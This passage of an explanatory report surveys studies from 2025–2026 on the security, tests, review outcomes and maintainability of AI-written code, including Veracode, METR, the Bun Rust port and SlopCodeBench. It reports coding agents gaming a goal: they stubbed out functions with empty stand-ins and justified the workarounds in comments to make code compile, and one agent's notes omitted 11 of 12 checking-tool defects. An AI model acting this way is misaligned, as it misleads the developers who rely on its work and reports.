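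The results may differ because the experiments used different tasks. Someone encrypting text has to pick a method, and a model can easily suggest an outdated one. In the shopping list task, the main risk was mishandling memory, a mistake students often make without AI. Both experiments were small and used OpenAI models from before ChatGPT.

### Veracode's repeated tests

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, has tested more than 100 models in four rounds. The latest round, described in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, covered 11 new models and 80 tasks in four programming languages. Each task could lead to one of four types of security flaw, and the models got no instructions about security.

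| Kind of flaw | What an attacker could do | Tasks completed securely |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Read or forge protected data | 87% |
| SQL injection | Run commands on the program's database | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in other visitors' browsers | 15% |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the program's log | 12% |

The average pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the first report, although the code ran or compiled almost every time. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, which can't combine to 56%. The headline figure probably covers a different set of models, but either way, models failed nearly half the tasks.

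The tasks cover only situations where a security mistake is likely, so the 44% failure rate doesn't apply to AI-written code in general. If one function in 20 involves such a situation and models get 44% of those wrong, about 2% of functions have a flaw. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined code closer to the ordinary kind. It used the static-analysis tool CodeQL on AI-generated files in public GitHub projects and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them.

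Veracode tested models on their own, not agents that can run a security scanner or teams that review the code. Veracode thinks models do badly on some flaws because avoiding them requires tracing user input through the whole system. When a model is asked for one function, the prompt doesn't show whether another part of the program already cleans the input, so some of the failures might be harmless in a real product.

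Even with a project to work in, agents can bring back vulnerabilities that people had already found and fixed. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports that 65% to 75% of leading agents' working patches did so. Checkmarx sells security testing, and its test, like Veracode's, covers places where a mistake is known to be possible.

Neither company reports how people do on the same tasks. The Android developers who copied insecure snippets from Stack Overflow would probably have failed many of those tasks. A much better comparison with people comes from Google, where AI-written C++ triggered fewer memory warnings than human-written C++. Memory errors are a major source of vulnerabilities in that language.

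### Detecting AI code in vulnerable projects

Researchers have also looked at real vulnerabilities and asked who wrote the code. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied commits to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from January 2022 to mid-2025. They also examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities.

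People had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities and AI the rest. Median severity was almost the same, at 7.0 for AI and 7.1 for people on a ten-point scale. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the vulnerabilities from AI over a network, compared with 80.8% of those from people, though the difference may only mean that developers use AI more for web software.

All of these results depend on a program that classifies code as human-written or AI-written, and it is often wrong. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of AI-generated files and human files from 2008 to 2010, and it classified 72% of them correctly. Its error rates imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. In the popular projects, it labelled only 25% of Java files and 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, and it attributed under 25% of vulnerabilities to AI. Human code mislabelled as AI-written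 could therefore account for all of those vulnerabilities and most of those files.

The detector also attributed 60% to 68% of code contributions in 2022 to AI. Wang and colleagues explain this by fast adoption of Copilot, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and fewer than half of developers reported using any AI tool in 2023. The study's conclusions also conflict, because AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed in every programming language, but usually fixed a larger share than it introduced in the comparison over time. The study is therefore weak evidence for either side.

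### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* detects AI involvement in vulnerable code from the signatures that AI tools leave in commits, rather than guessing from style. For each published vulnerability with a known fix, it finds the lines that the fix changed, uses the project's history to identify the commit that introduced the problem, and looks for a signature in that commit. A language model then checks whether the commit really caused the vulnerability.

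Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker found 78 vulnerabilities from AI-written code among 46,831 published advisories. Only 24% of those advisories had a fix to trace, so the 78 are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 cases the method could examine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports a rapid rise, from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

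Most AI-written code carries no signature, so the true number must be higher. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). Zhao's example was OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. Most traces of AI have disappeared from its history, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If the tracker missed 14 of every 15 cases everywhere, the true total would be about 1,200, or a tenth of the advisories it could trace.

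Even a complete count of the vulnerabilities traced to AI would not yet allow a fair comparison with human code. Faults in Linux used to go unfixed for about two or three years on average, and most agent-written code is newer than that. The count will almost certainly keep growing as people examine this code, even if the code is no worse than what people write by hand.

### The surge of 2026

The number of new vulnerabilities recorded in a year more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

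The change is clearest at Microsoft, which fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A year earlier, it averaged around 100 fixes a month (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

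Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the rise across the industry. He is probably right, but the evidence comes more from timing and statements like Microsoft's than from a count. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that VulnCheck could trace only 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, a few percent of those published. The true number may be higher, because people who find a flaw with AI don't have to mention it.

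By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and that share has stayed steady. At that rate, a doubled yearly total means about 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities instead of about 700. Google counts far fewer cases as exploited, but it also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

### More flaws found than fixed

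Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and had listed 37,966 possible ones as of 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had fixed 629.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted every flaw for which a fix exists, while VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its products. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

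Some of the others may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check and warns that these may include false alarms. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. The maintainers confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine.

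Unfixed flaws become more dangerous as the tools spread. Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. For serious flaws reported from January 2027 onward, it will give maintainers 30 days before publishing, down from 90. Attackers are also getting faster. Joos reports that the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

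AI can make a program less safe to use without adding any code to it. An old flaw does little harm while nobody knows about it, but it becomes a serious problem once attackers can find it easily and the maintainers have hundreds of other reports to read. A well-staffed team can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found, according to LWN's *Firefox*.

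### How old the vulnerable code is

Some vulnerable code is much older than any AI assistant. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, fixed three vulnerabilities in 2026, two of them found by an AI tool. One of the three had been in the code since about 2005, according to The Build's *Twenty Years, Three CVEs, One AI*. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in heavily tested projects.

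Nobody seems to have measured what share of the 2026 vulnerabilities is in code from before 2021. Anthropic's public entries list the project and the type of flaw, but not when the faulty code was written. Many of the projects, such as Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and LibreOffice, began long before AI assistants, but a project's age is only a rough guide to the age of its code because people keep adding to it. For example, one flaw is in the encryption library libgcrypt's code for ML-DSA, a signature method that became a US standard in 2024, so that flaw is almost certainly newer than Copilot.

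The speed of the surge is better evidence that most of the flaws are old. In about a year, Microsoft went from around 100 fixes a month to more than 1,400. Most of the code in Windows and Office was already there a year earlier, so a better search of that code could explain the 14-fold increase, but bad new code hardly could.

### Why the count can rise while new code improves

The number of recorded vulnerabilities can rise even when new code becomes more secure, because it also depends on how well people look for them. Suppose a product has 1,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities and new code adds 100 in the first year. Researchers find 5% of the total, or 55. The next year, new code adds only 50, but AI tools help researchers find 30% of all the undiscovered vulnerabilities, or about 330, six times as many as the year before.

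Once researchers have cleared most of the old flaws, the yearly count could fall even if new code is getting worse. People may then commonly make the opposite mistake and conclude that new code is more secure.

To show that new code has become less secure, researchers would need the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines, grouped by the year the code was written. If a search in 2026 found 60 vulnerabilities in 400,000 lines from 2018 and 120 in 2 million lines from 2025, the newer code would have twice as many vulnerabilities but a lower density, 0.06 per thousand lines against 0.15. Grouping by year of discovery would put all 180 under 2026 and hide the improvement.

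The search has to be equally thorough for both years, because counting only the vulnerabilities published so far would favour the 2025 code, which people have had less time to examine. The 2018 figure also has to include flaws that developers fixed, and lines they deleted, before 2026. Otherwise the older code would look better than it was. Georgia Tech's method of tracing a fix back to the original commit could show when a flaw was introduced, but only for the quarter or so of advisories that come with a fix.

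## How tests, review and documentation change the comparison

Counts of faults and vulnerabilities cover only the program itself, but whoever changes the code next also relies on its tests and documentation. An AI agent can write either in minutes. If most past projects had little of either, a program that comes with mediocre tests and a rough guide may be better overall than the old average, even when its code is no better.

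### What past projects had

*An Empirical Study of Adoption of Software Testing in Open Source Projects* (Kochhar et al., 2013) found test cases in about 62% of the more than 20,000 projects it examined. Developers don't necessarily run the tests a project has. *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller et al., 2015) recorded what 416 software engineers did in their code editors over five months and found that most did no testing there. The engineers spent about a quarter of their time on tests but believed it was half. The recordings missed tests that ran automatically on a server, so the engineers' code may have been better tested than these figures suggest.

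Documentation was probably worse. In GitHub's 2017 Open Source Survey, 93% of respondents had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, and 60% of contributors said they rarely or never worked on documentation.

Good testing could make a large difference to code quality. In *Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development*, Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues (2008) studied three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that used test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a small test first and then the code that makes it pass. The four teams had 40% to 90% fewer faults per thousand lines before release than similar teams at their companies that didn't use the method. Their managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. The teams weren't randomly assigned to the method, so some of the gain may have come from better engineers. But if the effect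 is close to that size, testing may matter more to code quality than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Agents could remove most of that extra time, so ordinary teams could meet the standard that only careful ones used to meet. There is little sign of this yet. In Harding's comparison, regular AI users wrote more test code than non-users, but only in proportion to their larger output.

### Whether the tests catch faults

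The usual measure of testing is coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A single test runs all seven lines of the table version of the shipping function:

```python
assert shipping(10, "DE") == 17
```

The same test runs only 5 of the 13 lines in the repeated version. Full coverage is weak evidence that a test catches faults, though. A 10-kilogram parcel is too light for the surcharge, so the test would still pass if the surcharge were 100 euros. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Among sets with the same number of tests, those with higher coverage were only slightly or moderately better at catching faults.

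Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many make a test fail. It might raise the surcharge from 10 to 11, or change "more than 20 kilograms" to "20 or more". The single test above would miss both. A second test, checking that sending 30 kilograms to Germany costs 51 euros, would catch the wrong surcharge, but only a test with a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms would catch the other fault.

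*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) shows that AI-written code can pass its tests and still contain defects. An AI system called C2SaferRust had rewritten several small Unix programs in Rust, keeping each rewritten piece only if the existing test scripts still passed. Researchers ran four of the programs on 8,574 test cases, compared the results with those of the original C versions, and found nine defects in three of the programs, all from rewrites that had passed. In `tail`, which prints the end of a file, a request for the last few bytes returned the last few lines instead. A test of `head`, which prints the beginning, missed lost output because it sent the output to a special file that discards everything written to it.

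The researchers then planted 1,892 faults to test their own checks, which caught only 20% of them. Some of the rest didn't change what the programs did, so no test could have caught them, but 935 could not be proved harmless. Of these, 619 were in code that none of the test cases ran. The other 316 were in code that did run, so a coverage report would not have shown the gap. Few programs of any size get as much testing as these four did.

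### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Neither measure detects a test that expects the wrong result. Suppose the shop's tariff sets the heavy limit at 25 kilograms but the code has 20. An agent asked to write tests for the finished function may read the code, work out that 22 kilograms to Germany costs 41.40 euros, and write a test that expects this price, although the correct price is 31.40. The test passes, and the function could get a perfect mutation score, because mutation testing treats the current code as correct. Someone who later corrects the limit will see the test fail and may put the mistake back.

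In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Dong Huang and colleagues (2024) asked eleven language models to write tests for correct and incorrect versions of code. On examples from real projects, tests written from incorrect code were 47% worse at detecting bugs than those written from correct code. Giving the models a plain-language description of what the code should do improved bug detection by about a third. People who write tests after the code can also mistake its errors for intended behavior, which is one reason to write the tests first.

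*TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI. One multiplication fault went unnoticed because the code that wrote to a list and the code that read from it both calculated the same wrong position, so the errors cancelled out. The project recorded 127 defects, 12 of them in the checking tools. The paper concludes that a check that only waits for an error message will miss most defects, so a useful check has to state the expected output and compare it with the actual output.

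### Code that passes its tests but not its review

A change can also pass good tests and still not be fit to merge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in August 2025 on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the same tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed all the human authors' tests, which it couldn't see. METR read 15 of the agent's PRs and judged that none was ready to merge.

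| Problem | 11 PRs that failed the tests | 4 PRs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The agent left too few tests in 14 of the 15 PRs. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish each of the four that passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken, so the agent's work was still useful. The comparison was also with people at their most careful, because METR picked only tasks whose human authors had written tests, in projects with very high standards. An agent that fell short there might still have done better work than the many projects with no tests.

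METR's March 2026 study was larger and better controlled. Four active maintainers of three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written PRs and 47 human-written PRs that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written PRs came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human-written PRs.

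The maintainers rejected about a third of the human work, which suggests that some rejections came down to taste or changed standards. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI by 0.68, the share of human work accepted. Averaged over the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 points with the adjustment and 35 without it. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the PRs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected PRs broke project conventions or were badly written, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

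METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones, a choice it describes as generous to AI. Given the 2025 results, the gap would probably have been wider if missing tests had counted, though asking the agents for tests might have closed part of it.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. It also doesn't claim to have compared AI and people on equal terms. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human PRs were finished versions that a project had already accepted. Human first drafts would have been a fairer comparison, and they might also have fallen well short of 68%. Google's comparison was fairer in this respect, because its reviewers, who objected more often to AI-generated changes, were looking at new proposals from both people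 and AI.

### Documentation and instructions for agents

Unlike a wrong test, which may eventually fail, a wrong comment causes no error. If someone raises the parcel surcharge to 12 euros but leaves a comment that gives it as 10, the program still runs and the comment misleads the next reader. An agent can produce pages of explanation from code, but it can only guess why the shop chose 20 kilograms unless someone has written that down. When Jahan's interviewees returned to AI-written code, they missed such reasons most.

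I don't know of a good count of how often AI-written documentation is wrong, but it can leave things out. In the *TinyMonOS* project, the agent's notes on its changes mentioned only one of the 12 defects in the checking tools, so someone who relied on the notes would have overestimated the checks.

Teams now also write documentation for coding agents, in project files with rules such as "always use named constants". *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether projects with such files lost less quality after adopting agents. It used difference-in-differences, as the Cursor study did, and focused on open-source projects that had not used AI code editors before adopting agents.

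| Change after adopting agents | Projects without instructions | Projects with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Share of comment lines | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

The projects with instructions added more code than the others, so slower growth can't explain their smaller rise in complexity. The shares of comment lines give little support to the idea that agents add excessive comments.

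Complexity rose by a statistically significant amount in both groups, but the difference between the two rises is not significant, going by the published standard errors (p is about 0.18 if the two estimates are independent). The evidence for a difference in warnings is even weaker.

Careful teams may also be more likely to write such files. Projects with instructions were more established, with a median of 174 GitHub stars against 55 for those without, and their teams may have reviewed more strictly, tested more and used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as a hypothesis to test. The results fit the amplifier argument, in which well-run teams get more from AI.

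The timing of the instruction files weakens the case that preparation protects a project. In the main group, only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had committed any before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that teams may have written the files in response to falling quality, which would make the files look less useful than they are. But the files could also look more useful than they are, if teams whose agents produced poor code gave up on them without writing instructions.

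These files may become outdated, as other documentation did. In a separate set of company projects, developers never changed 74% of such files after first committing them. A person who works on a project long enough learns which pages to distrust, but an agent starting a new task may follow an outdated rule as readily as a current one.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the language Zig without AI, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,000 lines into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation.

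He first spent three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents then translated 1,448 files, with up to 64 working at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The agents next worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and finally the failing tests. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

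The port counted as finished when it passed Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests, which made 1.4 million checks. Because the tests predated the port, the agents couldn't build their own misunderstandings into them, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

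The agents still took shortcuts. When told to make the code compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so in this case more documentation was a sign of worse code. Sumner then had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Even this test suite missed mistakes. By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. In one, a single line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version users receive, so the fault never appeared in the developers' test builds. In another, a temporary number that an agent had put in cut the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million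 to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The agent had marked the number as temporary in a comment, but nobody replaced it in time.

But by Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Some users noticed the difference. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, had a test in which memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. On the Rust version, it stayed below 120 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Claude Code was already using the new version by then, which Willison confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

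Part of the improvement came from switching to Rust, which Sumner chose because it frees memory automatically. The original human-written code also may not have been very good. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* quotes Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, who called it "hacks on top of hacks", although Kelley is hardly neutral about a well-known project that abandoned his language.

When Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, wrote in August, the public release was more than a month late. He thought the team was struggling with problems it hadn't prepared for, and counted over 5,000 open PRs. The release came on August 20. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list 202 fixed issues and describe at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, some web requests with short time limits timed out too early, and a function for deleting folders failed.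 *Bun v1.4.3*, from October, lists another 166 fixes.

The notes don't attribute any of these faults to the port. According to *Bun 1.4* (2026), the release announcement, the team had also rewritten the code for handling web connections and added more than 1,500 tests from Node.js, a rival program. The totals of fixed issues include both old and new bugs, so they can't measure the port's quality. Regressions are a more useful measure, and there are still far fewer known regressions than the 128 old bugs that Sumner lists, though nobody has compared the severity of the two groups.

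Bun was an unusually good candidate for a rewrite with AI. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz thinks such a port needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. By Kochhar's count, more than a third of open-source projects in 2013 had no tests at all for checking a port.

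## Whether findings about older models still hold

Claude Fable 5, which Sumner used to port Bun, is newer than almost every model in the studies described so far. Researchers need months to collect data and more months to publish, and Anthropic released five new versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. Even an accurate study can therefore be a poor guide to the agent a team uses today.

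The number of Opus models released since a study's data ended is a rough measure of the delay. There have been nine in all: Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 in 2025, and Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), the most current study in the table, is the source for the 2026 dates. Many of the other studies used other companies' models, so the count only indicates how far the technology has moved on.

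| Study | Models or tools | Period covered | Published | New Opus models since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANZ Bank's experiment | Copilot | June–July 2023 | February 2024 | 9 |
| GitHub's trial | Copilot | 2024 | November 2024 | 8 |
| Borg and colleagues, inherited code | Copilot, ChatGPT, Cursor | Late 2024 | 2025 | 8 |
| He and colleagues, Cursor projects | Early versions of Cursor's agent | Adoptions mostly August 2024–March 2025 | 2026 | 8 |
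| DORA's survey | Whatever respondents used | June–July 2025 | 2025 | 7 |
| Kraishan, revert rates | Five commercial agents | December 2024–July 2025 | September 2026 | 7 |
| METR, maintainers' reviews | Five models, the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Models up to September 2025 | March 2026 | 6 |
| Tran and colleagues, Google | Unnamed models | April 2025–April 2026 | August 2026 | 3 |
| Xia and Miller, survival of lines | Several agents | May 2025–May 2026 | 2026 | 2 or 3 |
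| Hua, model upgrades | Claude, up to Opus 5.5 | November 2025–October 2026 | November 2026 | 0 |

A new paper can describe old tools. When Kraishan's paper appeared, the newest pull requests it studied were more than a year old, and Anthropic had released six more Opus models in the meantime.

Some findings become outdated faster than others. In the laboratory study by Cotroneo and colleagues, 16% of DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions were missing or had invalid syntax, which hardly describes the agents of late 2026. But a larger codebase needs more maintenance whichever model wrote it. To find out how much else has changed, we need measurements that researchers repeated on successive models.

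### Rankings on the same tasks

Sonar, which sells the static-analysis tool SonarQube, gives each new model the same 4,444 short Java tasks and scans the results. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* compares two versions of GPT-5.6 with the previous model.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed their tests | 78.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
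| Bug warnings per million lines | 504 | 724 | 763 |
| Vulnerability warnings per million lines | 68 | 197 | 203 |
| Code smells per thousand lines | 17.1 | 17.6 | 23.3 |

Sol's code was correct more often than GPT-5.5's, but it drew 44% more bug warnings per line and nearly three times as many vulnerability warnings. Most of the rise in bug warnings came from one kind of mistake in concurrent code. Sol's 3.3-point lead in correctness is also less certain than it looks, because it amounts to about 19 tasks. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, only about 560 of the Java tasks come with tests.

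Code quality has also changed unevenly across Anthropic's models. Sonar's *The intelligence paradox* reports that issues rose from 15.15 to 18.33 per thousand lines between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the pass rate fell by about a point. Opus 5, released in July 2026, produced correct code much more often, and Sonar found fewer bugs and vulnerabilities per line in its code, but more code smells. OpenAI's earlier update from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 went better. Sonar's *New data on code quality* reports that the most severe vulnerabilities fell from 53 to 16 per million lines.

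Warnings per line are hard to compare across models because some write much more code than others for the same tasks. According to Sonar's *Claude Opus 4.7*, Opus 4.7 wrote 336,283 lines for the 4,444 tasks, less than half as many as GPT-5.5. If both models drew the same number of warnings, Opus 4.7 would have more than twice as many per line. Warnings per task would be a fairer measure because the tasks are identical, and by that measure Sol drew about 12% more than GPT-5.5.

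The newer models in Sonar's tests usually solve more tasks, but they don't reliably write tidier or safer code. Veracode's average security score has also barely changed between rounds of testing. Both companies test short pieces of code that no agent has scanned and corrected.

### Agents that extend their own code

Short tasks can't show whether an agent's early decisions make its later work harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, searching by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote every part of the tool specifically for Python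 at the first step has to rewrite much of it later.

The benchmark tracks two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than 10 separate paths through them. Orlanski and colleagues calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines.

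Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and four with 4 paths each, all 25 lines long. The large function scores 16 × 5 = 80 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 80/160, or 0.50. If the agent then adds a new feature to the large function, which grows to 24 paths and 36 lines, its score rises to 144 and erosion rises to 0.64.

In the original test of 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Every agent failed at least one test on every problem. In one run, the main function of a program written by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Orlanski and colleagues also mention EvoClaw, another benchmark that makes agents build on their own code, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

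Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work, has a *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard with scores for newer models. A step counts as solved only if the program also still passes all tests from earlier steps.

| Model | Effort setting | Steps solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
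| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 473 public Python projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Verbosity has clearly improved. GPT-6 Astra's score is less than a third of GPT-5.2 Codex's and slightly better than the average of the public projects. Erosion has improved less, and every model in the table still scores well above the public projects. As of late November 2026, the leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

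The effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem, matters about as much as the choice of model. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 had the same erosion as Opus 4.5 at high effort, but cost $0.99 a step instead of $2.53. At extra-high effort, its erosion was much lower, but it cost $4.17. A team can therefore use the newer model either to get better code or to spend less.

The public projects are an imperfect human baseline because nobody asked people to solve the same 36 problems, and the latest versions probably contain some AI-written code. The agents also had no reviewer and weren't told to keep their code tidy. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the projects' average, but it solved only 9.2% of the steps. Such instructions improved the models' initial code, but in most cases the code still got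 worse from step to step.

In the same study, 59% of the 321 human projects with enough history on both sides of January 2024 had higher erosion afterwards, but the median rise was only 0.014.

### Real pull requests across model upgrades

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined tasks that developers chose rather than fixed benchmark tasks. It covered 9,428 pull requests (PRs) by five agents in public Python projects. The projects merged about 77% of these PRs, and the merge rate stayed fairly stable from quarter to quarter. In a comparison of 2,275 merged agent PRs with the same number by people, the agents' PRs were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely.

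These quarters are four equal parts of the time each project had been using agents, not calendar quarters, so they don't show a trend across models. One project's first quarter could fall in February 2025 and another's in October. The data also end on 20 November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 came out. The flat merge rate shows that agents' PRs did not become more acceptable as projects got used to agents, but it doesn't show whether better models would have changed that.

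Hua's study is a much better test of the model itself because a US export-control directive interrupted access to Fable 5. The cutoff began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, and lasted 19 days, during which most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8. Hua compared the PRs of 297 Fable 5 users with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of PRs merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five model upgrades and found no significant change in their merge rates.

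Merging is weak evidence of quality here, because in a sample of the PRs, 95% were merged by their own authors and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Automated checks are more informative. Of the PRs with these checks, 19% failed at least one, so a better model had room to improve, but the failure rate changed by only 0.3 points after a model upgrade (−1.4 to +2.0). Reverts were too rare to compare.

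Hua found that a change in which developers were opening pull requests (PRs) explained an apparent improvement after Opus 5 came out. The share of PRs with a failed check went from 22.8% to 11.0%, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The study covers only PRs whose descriptions name the model, about 1% of merged Claude Code PRs, and only one week on either side of an upgrade.

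### Whether better models mean better shipped code

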